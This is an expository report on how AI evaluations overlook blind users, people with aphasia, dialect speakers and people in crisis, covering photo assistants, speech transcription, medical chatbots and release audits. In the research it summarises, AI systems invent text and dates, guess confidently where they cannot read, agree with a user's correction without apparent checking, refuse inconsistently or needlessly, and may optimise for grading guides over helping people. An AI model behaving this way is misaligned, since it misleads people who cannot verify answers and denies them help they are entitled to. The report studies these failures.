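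In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4V made a suggestion, such as taking a clearer picture, in 63% of its responses to unanswerable questions. The experts did so in 27% of theirs, and the other five models in 3% to 15%. GPT-4V also made suggestions in 35% of its responses to answerable questions, and some of those suggestions would have led people to retake a photo unnecessarily.

When a system declines to answer, its advice has to match the reason the photograph is inadequate. One person asked for the expiry date on a packet of non-dairy cheese. Gemini made up a date. GPT-4V said that the image was too blurred and asked for a clearer one, while the expert said that the date was not visible in the picture. If the date was on the other side of the packet, a sharper photograph of the same side would not show it.

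The *VB* benchmark (2026) tests this skill. Models must say why a picture cannot support an answer, using a code for each reason. The benchmark also makes small changes to check that a model changes its judgement only when the evidence changes. Recognising that a question is unanswerable is evidently easier than explaining why. In He and Chen's tests, the classifier that used first-word scores chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time. Only 26% of its responses also had the right content, which for an unanswerable question meant correctly explaining what was missing.

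Stored photographs can show whether a model gives the right reason for declining, but not whether the user's next picture is better. To measure that, a tester has to have blind participants photograph real objects and follow the system's advice. The useful results are the share who get a right answer within, say, three photographs, the share who end up with a wrong one, and how long it takes.

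## Safety tests and the speech, writing and conversations they leave out

An app that declines to read a blurred medicine label avoids a possible harm. Safety tests measure how often AI systems avoid harm more generally, for example by refusing to help with an attack or by sending someone with dangerous symptoms to a doctor. Most of the inputs are short texts that researchers or language models wrote for the tests, so the scores may overstate how well systems protect people who speak or write differently.

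The evidence suggests this, but it is weaker than the evidence on photographs. Much of it comes from simulated patients, and some of the models tested are several years old.

### What a safety test contains

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English. About half were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them. Language models generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets contained real users' conversations with a model.

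More than half of the datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones, so a group missing from an early dataset can easily be missing from later ones too. The review covers only public text datasets, and developers' private tests may be broader.

Newer tests have similar limits. *TRACE* (2026) has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, sampled from two older collections. Its unsafe prompts come from a dataset built for safety testing, and its prompts from real conversations are all ones that the earlier researchers had labelled safe. The test therefore cannot measure how a model handles a dangerous request in a real user's own words.

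*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) helps fill the language gap with 5,717 prompts in Kazakh. They average six words, and the longest has 16. That is a reasonable length for a direct question, but someone describing an illness may write several paragraphs, and someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours before mentioning suicide.

### Harmful answers and missed warnings

A system can fail an unusual user in two ways, which need different tests. It may give a harmful answer to a harmless request, such as telling someone with a serious infection to stay at home because it misinterprets a message with typing errors. Or its safeguards, the parts of the system meant to catch danger, may fail to detect it in what the user says. Safeguards include training to refuse certain requests and separate programs that check for signs of suicidal intent. If someone hints at suicide in a dialect that such a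 program handles poorly, the conversation may continue as normal.

A tester can look for harmful answers by sending the same harmless request in several forms and checking whether the advice stays right. Testing a safeguard involves sending the same dangerous content in several forms and counting how often the safeguard reacts. The test also needs harmless inputs from the same group of people, because a safeguard that reacts to everything they say is useless to them. As with abstention, a developer can make the safeguard's reaction rate look good on either dangerous or harmless inputs at the expense of the other.

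### Invented sentences in transcripts of people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard for people to express themselves. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, on 13,140 recordings of about one sentence each. Of these, 5,335 were of people with aphasia, and the rest were of a control group without speech impairments. The researchers ran every recording through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023, looked for extra text that differed between the two runs, and checked the suspicious cases by hand.

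Whisper invented text for 187 of the recordings, 1.7% of those from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but a transcript of the recording added instructions for dipping sticks of butter in egg wash. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as a killing, a made-up illness or a false name. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same both times.

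Pauses are a likely reason Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia. Their recordings had no detectable speech for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper invented text more often when the pauses were longer. Once Koenecke and colleagues allowed for pauses, number of words and the speakers' backgrounds, the remaining effect of aphasia was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A test of fluent speech would contain few such pauses.

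OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023. When the researchers reran the 187 recordings that December, only 12 still produced invented text, nine from people with aphasia and three from the control group. Both groups improved greatly, but the control group improved more. In the spring, recordings from people with aphasia had been about 1.4 times as likely as the control group's to produce invented text. Judging by the 12 that remained, they were now about 4.4 times as likely. The second ratio is very uncertain because it is based on so few failures, but it shows why a developer should recheck each group after a fix.

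A follow-up by some of the same researchers appeared in June 2026, although its transcripts date from October 2023. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services using word error rate, the standard measure:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) / words spoken

Every service's error rate was six to ten percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The average also hid a large difference between types of aphasia. Across the services, the error rate was about 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who speak in full sentences but use wrong words or sounds, and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words.

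Of the six services, only Whisper invented text. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 cases, 53 of them in recordings from people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of that group's recordings, compared with about 0.2% of the control group's. Whisper had the highest word error rate for the most severe type of aphasia, but the third-lowest for the mildest type. Word error rate counts a made-up drug the same as a repeated "and", so a hospital that chose a service by this measure could easily pick one that invents medical details.

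### Newer speech systems

The problem is at least partly fixable. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful made-up text on the recordings from the first study, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

Whisper still needed work in 2026, when *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* proposed another remedy. That paper cites a finding from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) that a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of clips in which nobody spoke. The 2025 study used such clips to provoke errors, so the rate on ordinary speech should be far lower, but the result supports the idea that silence and background noise trigger these errors.

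Other conditions cause more ordinary mistakes. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports on voice commands from 83 people. Whisper's word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for speakers with dementia, but hardly different for those with mild cognitive impairment.

Dysarthria, in which damage to the nerves or muscles used for speech makes words slurred or uneven, has a larger effect. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) summarises research showing that error rates often exceed 30% for moderate cases and 60% for severe ones.

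A safeguard that checks transcripts depends on these systems. If a third of the words are wrong, the transcript of a sentence about an overdose may not mention the overdose. None of these studies measured how often that happens, though a speech test could easily include it.

Refusals can also be mistakes, and a safety test that counts every refusal as a success would miss them. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested whether models transcribe dysarthric speech better when the prompt describes the speaker's condition. With that description, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4% without it. It refused 52% of short utterances, such as commands to a digital assistant, because it treated the words it was supposed to transcribe as instructions to itself.

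### Typing errors and tone

Typing errors are common in questions about health. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites research that found them in roughly 14% of health searches.

To see how such details affect medical advice, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), changed about 200 patient messages in nine ways that should not alter the advice. Some came from Reddit and the others were computer-written questions from imaginary cancer patients. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered both versions. Models can give different advice even when someone asks the same question twice, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. These are four of the nine changes, in percentage points above it:

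| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful or dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out, so a developer looking only at the average would have seen no problem.

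In a separate test on diagnosis, seven changes, including typing errors, capital letters and removing the patient's gender, each lowered accuracy by five to nine points. It is odd that such different changes had such similar effects, and something in the test procedure may account for part of the drop.

A small language model made the tone changes and sorted the answers into categories, and all four models are now old. A follow-up from September 2026, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues), improves on this work by adding a human comparison. Ten physicians and five models decided whether patients should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

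On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9, but affected the physicians much less. The right answer was the majority view of three physicians, which gives the physicians some advantage.

Rewriting a message might also accidentally make it describe a more serious illness, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of change, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' own average hardly moved, as selecting cases this way almost guarantees. GPT-4o's loss is small enough that the choice of model seems to matter more than models' general sensitivity to wording.

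The two studies also found different kinds of error. In the first, the changes tended to make the models recommend too little care. In the second, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the changes made this worse. A tester should count both kinds of error, because a model that sends everyone to hospital would score perfectly on a test that counts only missed emergencies.

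### A patient's own voice, and dialect

Medical tests for AI models usually describe a patient in a clinician's words. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, took 1,000 cases from medical exam questions and had a language model retell each in three voices. One was clinical, one reflected worries about money and work, and one drew on family, tradition and metaphor. Another step checked that each retelling kept every original fact. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the third. Every model did worse on both patient voices, and there was no sign that larger models were less affected.

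In one case a patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". In the clinical version, the patient has no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models chose the right disease from the clinical version, but eight chose a different dementia that typically causes hallucinations when given the patient's version, apparently because the patient had mentioned spirits.

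The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and many added details such as a home remedy. Neither difference explained the gap in accuracy. But the software also used a setting that made the patient versions more varied, and physicians rated them somewhat less realistic. The drop of about ten points may therefore be larger or smaller for real patients. All 12 models were also small compared with leading commercial ones.

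Tests of dialect have the same weakness. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a language model to translate questions word for word into African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had tremors for a week" became "I been having tremors for a week". This isolates the grammar, much as blur added by software isolates one flaw in a photograph, but it does not reproduce what speakers of the dialect would choose to mention or how they would spell it. Different ways of signalling the same group also led to different conclusions about bias, which is another reason for caution.

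In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal added a fixed question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the answers that different groups received. Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to just under half of the medical questions. On average, it was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention.

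That share would be lower for typical questions, because Kearney and colleagues chose questions on which the model was most uncertain. People from different groups may also have talked about different subjects, so writing style may not explain the whole difference. The study measures whether answers are consistent and does not show which group got better advice.

The clearest result on dialect comes from the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, in which real speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded at shopping tasks less often than speakers of Standard American English. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with medical questions or people in distress.

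### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

All of these studies tested models on finished messages. In a randomised trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, people had to write the messages themselves. About 1,300 members of the public in the UK received descriptions of medical situations and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling their doctor or going to an urgent clinic. Some used one of three chatbots, while the control group used whatever else they liked, such as a web search.

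According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the chatbot users identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the control group on either measure. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article by the researchers, adds that the chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify the right condition.

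When the researchers gave the same descriptions directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in the vast majority of cases, but most people did not come away with that information. Some may have left out an important symptom, and others may have received the right suggestion and not recognised it. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that slight changes to the wording of a question could also change the advice dramatically.

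The study first appeared in 2025, so its chatbots date from that year or earlier, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also not ill and worked from a written description. A person in pain might describe the symptoms worse than they did, or better because they had felt them.

The participants were ordinary members of the public, with no particular disability or dialect. The usual test with photographs represents most users fairly well and leaves out a minority, but people who give a complete and orderly account of a medical problem in one message may be unusual. A developer of a medical chatbot therefore needs to test it with real people before deciding which small groups to add.

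### The same symptoms in six languages

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times under each condition. The model rated the symptoms almost equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. But it recommended an emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and none of the Japanese or Hindi runs.

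Poor translation does not seem to be the reason, because translating the Japanese prompt back into English gave results similar to the original English. The model apparently inferred where the patient lived from the language of the prompt. When Wong added that the patient was in the United States, emergency recommendations for prompts in other languages rose by as much as 76.7 points. Mentioning Tokyo in an English prompt lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%.

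Advice can sensibly vary by country because health systems differ. The person at risk is a Japanese speaker in Chicago who does not think to mention the city. The test covered only one set of symptoms and one model, and with 30 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even when the observed rate is zero. Still, a gap as large as that between 0% and 30% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

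Models that learned to refuse harmful requests mainly from English examples have often refused less consistently in other languages, particularly those with little training text. The size of this difference in current models is hard to judge from outside, and most public safety datasets can't be used to measure it because they are only in English. Translating an English dataset is a useful start, but the translations will still be fluent and may miss the slang and indirect phrases that people use for drugs, violence or self-harm.

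### People in crisis

A crisis may change how a person writes for a few days or weeks, so testers can't recruit these users as a fixed group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimates of their number. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups can overlap. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the first group included about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*).

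About 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 2,000 messages would probably contain none. OpenAI therefore built separate tests. For each of the three areas, it collected more than 1,000 conversations likely to produce a bad response and had software grade the model's replies. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 92% of the conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the previous version. The score rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

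OpenAI also estimated the improvement in real conversations and had clinicians compare replies. Converting the test scores into the fall in unsatisfactory replies puts the three methods side by side:

| Area | Automated test | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% fewer | 65% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% fewer | 65% fewer | 52% fewer |
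| Emotional reliance | 94% fewer | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the GPT-5 of August 2025, so some difference in the results is expected. But the automated test shows by far the largest improvement in two of the three areas. OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance, so the model may have improved more at following the guides than at helping people. The clinicians' judgments are a useful check on this, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

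The estimates for real conversations depend on first finding the right conversations. If 1,500 of every million users were at risk, a detector that flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 who were not, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

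A detector can also consistently miss the same people, such as those who write in a certain dialect or language, or who only hint at their distress. Their conversations will then be missing from both the estimate of how many users are in crisis and any measure of how well the model responds to the crises that are detected. The measured safety of real conversations could look excellent while the safeguard misses a whole group. To check for this, someone has to read a sample of conversations that the detector did not flag. Because crises are so rare, it makes sense to take more of that sample from groups whose writing differs from the detector's training data.

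Routing distressed users to a better model has the same weakness, because it helps only those whose distress the system detects. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company said apply safety rules more consistently.

The same report mentions planned protections for teenagers, but there is very little public evidence on younger users. The October 2025 results do not separate teenagers from adults. Children may spell unusual words by sound, use slang that adults do not know, or describe abuse without a word for it. A developer whose product is open to teenagers could report its existing safety scores by age group. For young children, it would need parents' consent and expert help to collect suitable examples.

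OpenAI's figures are more than a year old, and its models have changed several times since. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company said it would add tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies for future models.

### Long conversations

A safeguard that works on the first message may fail on the hundredth. By then the model has many friendly replies of its own to stay consistent with, and the user may have revealed the danger gradually. OpenAI built another set of long conversations from real situations, again choosing ones likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable.

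What that means for a user depends on whether 95% is the share of replies or of whole conversations, which OpenAI does not specify. If it were the share of replies, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with 50 of them would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Failures in the same conversation probably tend to occur together, so the real chance would be lower. A tester should report the share of conversations with any serious failure and where in the conversation the first one occurred. An average over all replies would obscure one serious failure among 99 harmless replies.

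Stored conversations are also harder to reuse than stored photographs. A blurred picture of a can is the same for every model, but each message in a conversation responds to the model's last reply, so a transcript made with an old model contains that model's mistakes. A tester can give a new model the transcript up to some point and grade its next reply. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but it does not show whether the new model would have let the conversation reach that point. Simulated users can continue the conversation, with the drawbacks described earlier. It would be unethical to ask people in a real crisis to take part in a test, so a developer has to combine these partial methods with clinicians' reviews of real conversations that users have agreed to share.

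### What text allows that photographs do not

A message full of typing errors usually still contains the facts, while a blurred photograph may have lost the name of a medicine for good. Software can therefore clean up the message before the model answers. Singh and colleagues tried this by having each model rewrite the patient's story as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary alone. In the 11 models that could do it, the gap between clinical and patient voices shrank from 9.8 points to 4.7. Accuracy on the patient voices rose by 3.9 points, and accuracy on the clinical voice fell by 1.2. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking reduced the gap by only 14%.

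Rewriting also has risks. The models sometimes added plausible details that the patient had never mentioned. The instructions also told them to leave out emotion, metaphor, money worries and family pressure. Leaving these out may help with a diagnosis, but they are among the signs a safeguard would need to notice a person in crisis. Developers of products that rewrite messages should therefore give their safeguards the original text as well, and test them on it.

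Users can rephrase too, and a sighted person can read the reply and compare it with what they meant. Someone who dictates a shopping list will probably notice if the transcript includes a sentence about a killing. This is an advantage over a blind person who asks what is in a can, but it depends on who reads the output and what they know. People with aphasia often have trouble writing as well as speaking, so rewording a request may be difficult for them. A doctor who reads a transcript a week later may not remember what the patient said. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper had processed more than seven million doctor visits.

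Being able to see helps people even less when they are judging advice. Participants in the Oxford trial could read the chatbots' answers but chose the right action less than half the time. Someone who already knew which symptoms were dangerous could have caught a wrong answer, but would have had less reason to ask.

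## Deciding on release and checking afterwards

To decide what to release, a developer needs a separate pass mark for each use of the product, set before it sees the results for each group. A single pass mark makes little sense, because misreading a dose does far more harm than misnaming a colour.

### One assistant, three decisions

Suppose a developer tests a photograph assistant on blind people's pictures of clothing, food and medicine labels. The test has 800 independent photographs in each category, and a careful person could answer every question from the picture. These results are invented, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

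| Use | Right | Wrong | Declined | Limit on wrong answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 88% (86–90) | 8% (6–10) | 4% (3–5) | 15% | Release |
| Food | 79% (76–82) | 9% (7–11) | 12% (10–14) | 10% | Release with human help on offer, but not for allergens |
| Medicine labels | 60% (57–63) | 6% (4–8) | 34% (31–37) | 1% | Restrict: pass the question to a person |

The developer should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval for wrong answers. Clothing passes easily. Medicine labels have the lowest rate of wrong answers but are the only clear failure, because their limit is much stricter. The 6% rate also understates the errors a user would experience, because the assistant declined a third of the medicine-label questions. About 9% of the answers it gave were wrong.

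To pass the 1% limit on 800 photographs, the assistant could make at most two errors. A test this size could not confirm a limit of 0.1%, because even if the assistant made no errors, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

Food is borderline because the true rate could be above or below 10%. If it is 9%, the developer would need about 3,100 photographs to narrow the margin of error to one percentage point. Raising the assistant's threshold for answering and testing it again on new photographs would probably take less work.

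Mistakes on "food" questions also vary widely in seriousness. Confusing tomato soup with mushroom soup is an inconvenience, but missing peanuts in a list of ingredients could kill someone, so allergen questions belong under the medicine limit.

The developer needs a limit on refusals too, and separate results for photographs that nobody can read.

The limits of 15%, 10% and 1% are judgments, and blind people should help make them because they live with the consequences of both errors and refusals. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes how, for the 2025 comparison of open models, researchers worked with blind and visually impaired people on a questionnaire, then used the answers to choose what to test. A developer could ask the same people which errors they would tolerate.

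Some users want AI systems to work equally well for everyone before they are released. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 people with and without disabilities in 2025. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) quotes a respondent who wanted vendors to test AI captions on people with different kinds of speech, publish the results, and withdraw any model that worked less well for some of them. Such a rule would expose differences that averages hide, but on its own it would allow a system that misreads medicine labels equally often for everyone. A developer should therefore apply the limits on error first and then check for differences between groups.

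### Restrictions, warnings and human help

Developers already restrict some uses of their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A photograph assistant could similarly block questions about medicine doses.

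That restriction would be hard to apply only to blind users, because a general assistant usually doesn't know who is blind. An app can detect that a screen reader is running, but many people with low vision don't use one, and some users would not want the app to infer a disability. The developer could instead base the rule on the question and the picture, so that the assistant declines to read a dose from a blurred or cut-off label, whoever sent it.

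A user who gets a refusal can try the same photograph in another app. In Garg and colleagues' survey of 86 blind and low-vision people, 33 used ChatGPT to identify products and 25 used Ray-Ban Meta glasses. A restriction therefore works best if the assistant also offers a safer alternative, such as a call to a sighted volunteer or a pharmacist. One respondent mentioned ScripTalk, which reads medicine information from an electronic tag on the packet.

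Warnings alone are weak protection. Several tools warn against using AI to read medication labels, but 45% of the survey's respondents would still mostly rely on AI alone for this, and 37% would do so to check for allergens. In their two-week diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told participants not to base any critical decision solely on the app's answers, but participants still asked it to identify medicines and confirm doses. This shows that a warning won't prevent such questions, though it doesn't prove that participants acted on the answers.

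The assistant should offer to connect the user to a sighted person, but not do so automatically, because users' preferences depend on the question. When safety mattered most, 46 of the 86 respondents leaned towards help from a sighted person. More than half preferred AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with a stranger.

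Delaying the whole product makes sense when the developer can't separate the dangerous use from the rest. Glasses that continuously describe a street, for example, will describe crossings and traffic whether or not the user asks about them.

### The 2023 pilot with Be My Eyes

The best-known example of testing with blind users before a wide release is a pilot by OpenAI and Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. In 2023 they built Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe photographs from a user's phone. Be My Eyes announced that it would start with a small group of users and add more over the following weeks.

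OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a public account of how the company tested the model and what risks it found, reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the tool between March and early August 2023. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers found hallucinations and basic errors, sometimes stated with misplaced confidence. In one case, the system described a dish that was not on the menu. OpenAI reports that errors became noticeably less frequent and less severe during the pilot, and that testers noticed the system reading text better and giving fuller descriptions.

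Because risks remained, Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could also switch immediately from the AI to a human volunteer.

The pilot also showed that the model's safety rules kept testers from getting information they wanted. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and their relatives', because sighted people get this information by looking. OpenAI had privacy and bias concerns about analysing faces, but said it was designing a way to describe people without naming them. A test with sighted users would probably not have shown how much these descriptions mattered.

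The pilot was a good way to learn what users need, but it was much weaker as a measurement. OpenAI's account contains no error rate, no separate result for flawed photographs and no count of how often the tool declined to answer, and it relies on problems that the testers noticed. The card's accuracy tests across demographic groups measured how well the model recognised the gender, race and age of people shown in photographs, not how well it served the people taking them.

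A pilot that size could have produced a useful estimate of the error rate. If 200 testers had each agreed to share 20 photographs, an accuracy of 75% would have had a margin of error of about 2.3 points, assuming the within-person correlation of 0.1 used earlier.

The cards for newer models are much longer, but a card's length alone does not show how reliable a model will be for a blind user. In a September 2026 update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to photographs. To support a claim about blind users, a card would need to state how many blind people supplied the pictures, how many of the pictures were flawed, and how often the model was right, was wrong or gave no answer on each kind. An overall score on an image benchmark does not include that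 information.

### What everyday use has revealed

Blind people now use these tools heavily. In Hanuschock and Silverman's data on 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images, 51% did so at least once a day. Almost all (93%) used it to read text, and 76% used it to find out details such as what was in a can.

Of the 290, 61 (21%) said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 of 332 sighted users (9%). One asked how to use a tube of skin medicine and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Another would have made serious errors on a tax form without a human check.

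The gap between 21% and 9% does not show that each answer is riskier for a blind person. Only 9% of sighted users relied on the tools daily, so blind users had far more chances to encounter an error. The survey question also covered mistakes that only made life harder. But the count leaves out anyone who was harmed without realising the description was wrong.

Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey described errors that they took a long time to notice. One person became suspicious about a medicine only when the prescription seemed to be lasting too long, and called the pharmacy. Another learned that an app had misidentified a lotion when someone mentioned the white cast the lotion had left on their skin. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never had a sighted person check a product description.

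Bad photographs remain a large part of the problem. About two thirds of those who answered said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident they knew why a photograph had failed. Several tools flag poor photographs without explaining how to fix them, which is little help to someone who has never seen a photograph.

In the diary study, researchers checked the app's answers against the pictures. About 92% of its opening descriptions contained no hallucination, but its answers to follow-up questions were much worse, especially when it had to read. Of 156 answerable questions about text or graphics, the app gave a fully or partly wrong answer to 54 (35%) and abstained on 28 (18%). Anyone who judged the app by its opening descriptions would have badly overestimated how well it could read text such as a dose.

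The app also refused inconsistently. It wouldn't read some people the names or addresses on their own post, although it probably could, but it read one participant a full letter about his salary. When text was illegible, it seldom declined to answer and usually gave a confident guess instead. A blind user needs nearly the opposite, which is for the app to read out legible text and say when it can't read something.

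*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, first in a laboratory at the University of Maryland and then in a ten-day diary study of daily use, during which they submitted 363 conversations. Participants said most of these went well, but some accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs that they had no easy way to check.

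Participants could catch an error when they already knew roughly what to expect. One heard that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it could not be that old. Another heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was really $69.99. The app answered yes, but the researchers could not tell whether it had analyzed the picture again or only repeated the suggestion. An app's agreement with a user's correction is therefore poor evidence that the new answer is right.

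### Why complaints and usage figures miss these failures

Most software companies watch complaints, ratings and usage after release. All three can look healthy while a product fails its blind users.

The number of complaints depends on how many errors people notice:

complaints = answers × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose sighted users get wrong answers 5% of the time and notice 90% of them, while blind users get wrong answers 9% of the time and notice half of them, the share in Hong and Kacorri's experiment. If both groups report a tenth of the errors they notice, each group sends 450 complaints per 100,000 answers. The developer would see no difference between the groups, although blind users get wrong answers almost twice as often.

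Complaints can even fall because errors have become harder to spot. Suppose a new model makes as many errors as the old one, but its errors sound more plausible. If blind users notice a quarter of them instead of half, their complaints will halve, and a developer could easily mistake this for an improvement.

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), an earlier report on the same survey, offers some evidence that people judge accuracy differently when they can't check it. Disabled users were more likely than non-disabled users to call AI image descriptions mostly accurate (56% against 46%), but less likely to say the same of captions (51% against 59%). The report's explanation, that disabled people detect caption errors more easily, is plausible because a deaf person can often see who is speaking and how others react. But disabled users may also rate image descriptions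 more generously because the alternative is often no description.

Ratings have a similar weakness. In the diary study, participants gave only 31 of 446 completed entries (7%) one of the two lowest satisfaction scores, though 22% of the answers to their questions were wrong. These figures count different things, but the difference is too large to ignore. In the Maryland laboratory, one participant rated the app's response "helpful" even though she could not find the door with it. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that people may want to be positive about a technology they are testing. Asking her whether she had found the door would have been more informative.

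Without asking users, a developer can't tell from usage figures whether they succeeded or gave up. Of the 363 conversations that the Maryland researchers grouped by length and reported outcome, 286 were short and successful, with a median of two rounds, and another 53 were unsuccessful, with a median of three. In one of the unsuccessful conversations, a woman took three photographs of a razor's box, never captured the instructions and stopped.

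A product's average success rate can rise because the users it serves badly stop using it. Suppose 600 users get a right answer 90% of the time and another 400 get one 50% of the time, for an average of 74%. If half of the second group leaves, the average among the remaining users rises to 80%, although the product has not improved for anyone.

Many users check an AI system's answers in ways the developer never sees. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people who tested tools in familiar, low-risk settings, used their other senses, asked sighted people or switched between apps. When someone gets a wrong answer from one app and the right one from another, the first app's developer has no record of the error.

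### Audits, panels and comparison with people

An audit checks the system's answers instead of relying on users' impressions. The developer asks users for permission to review some of their photographs, draws a random sample and has people mark the answers. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues provide a good model. They first decided whether each picture contained enough information to answer the question. They then sorted the responses to answerable questions into seven categories, with separate ones for partly wrong answers, incomplete answers, refusals and technical failures.

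The sample has to include conversations that ended after one or two messages, because some of those users gave up. It also needs extra medicine questions, because a random sample would contain too few to check a 1% limit.

Privacy is the main difficulty. About one in six diary entries contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive papers if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI if the images went to a technology company. Saving or sharing images based on consent hidden in the terms of service would therefore take away the privacy that led many people to choose the tool.

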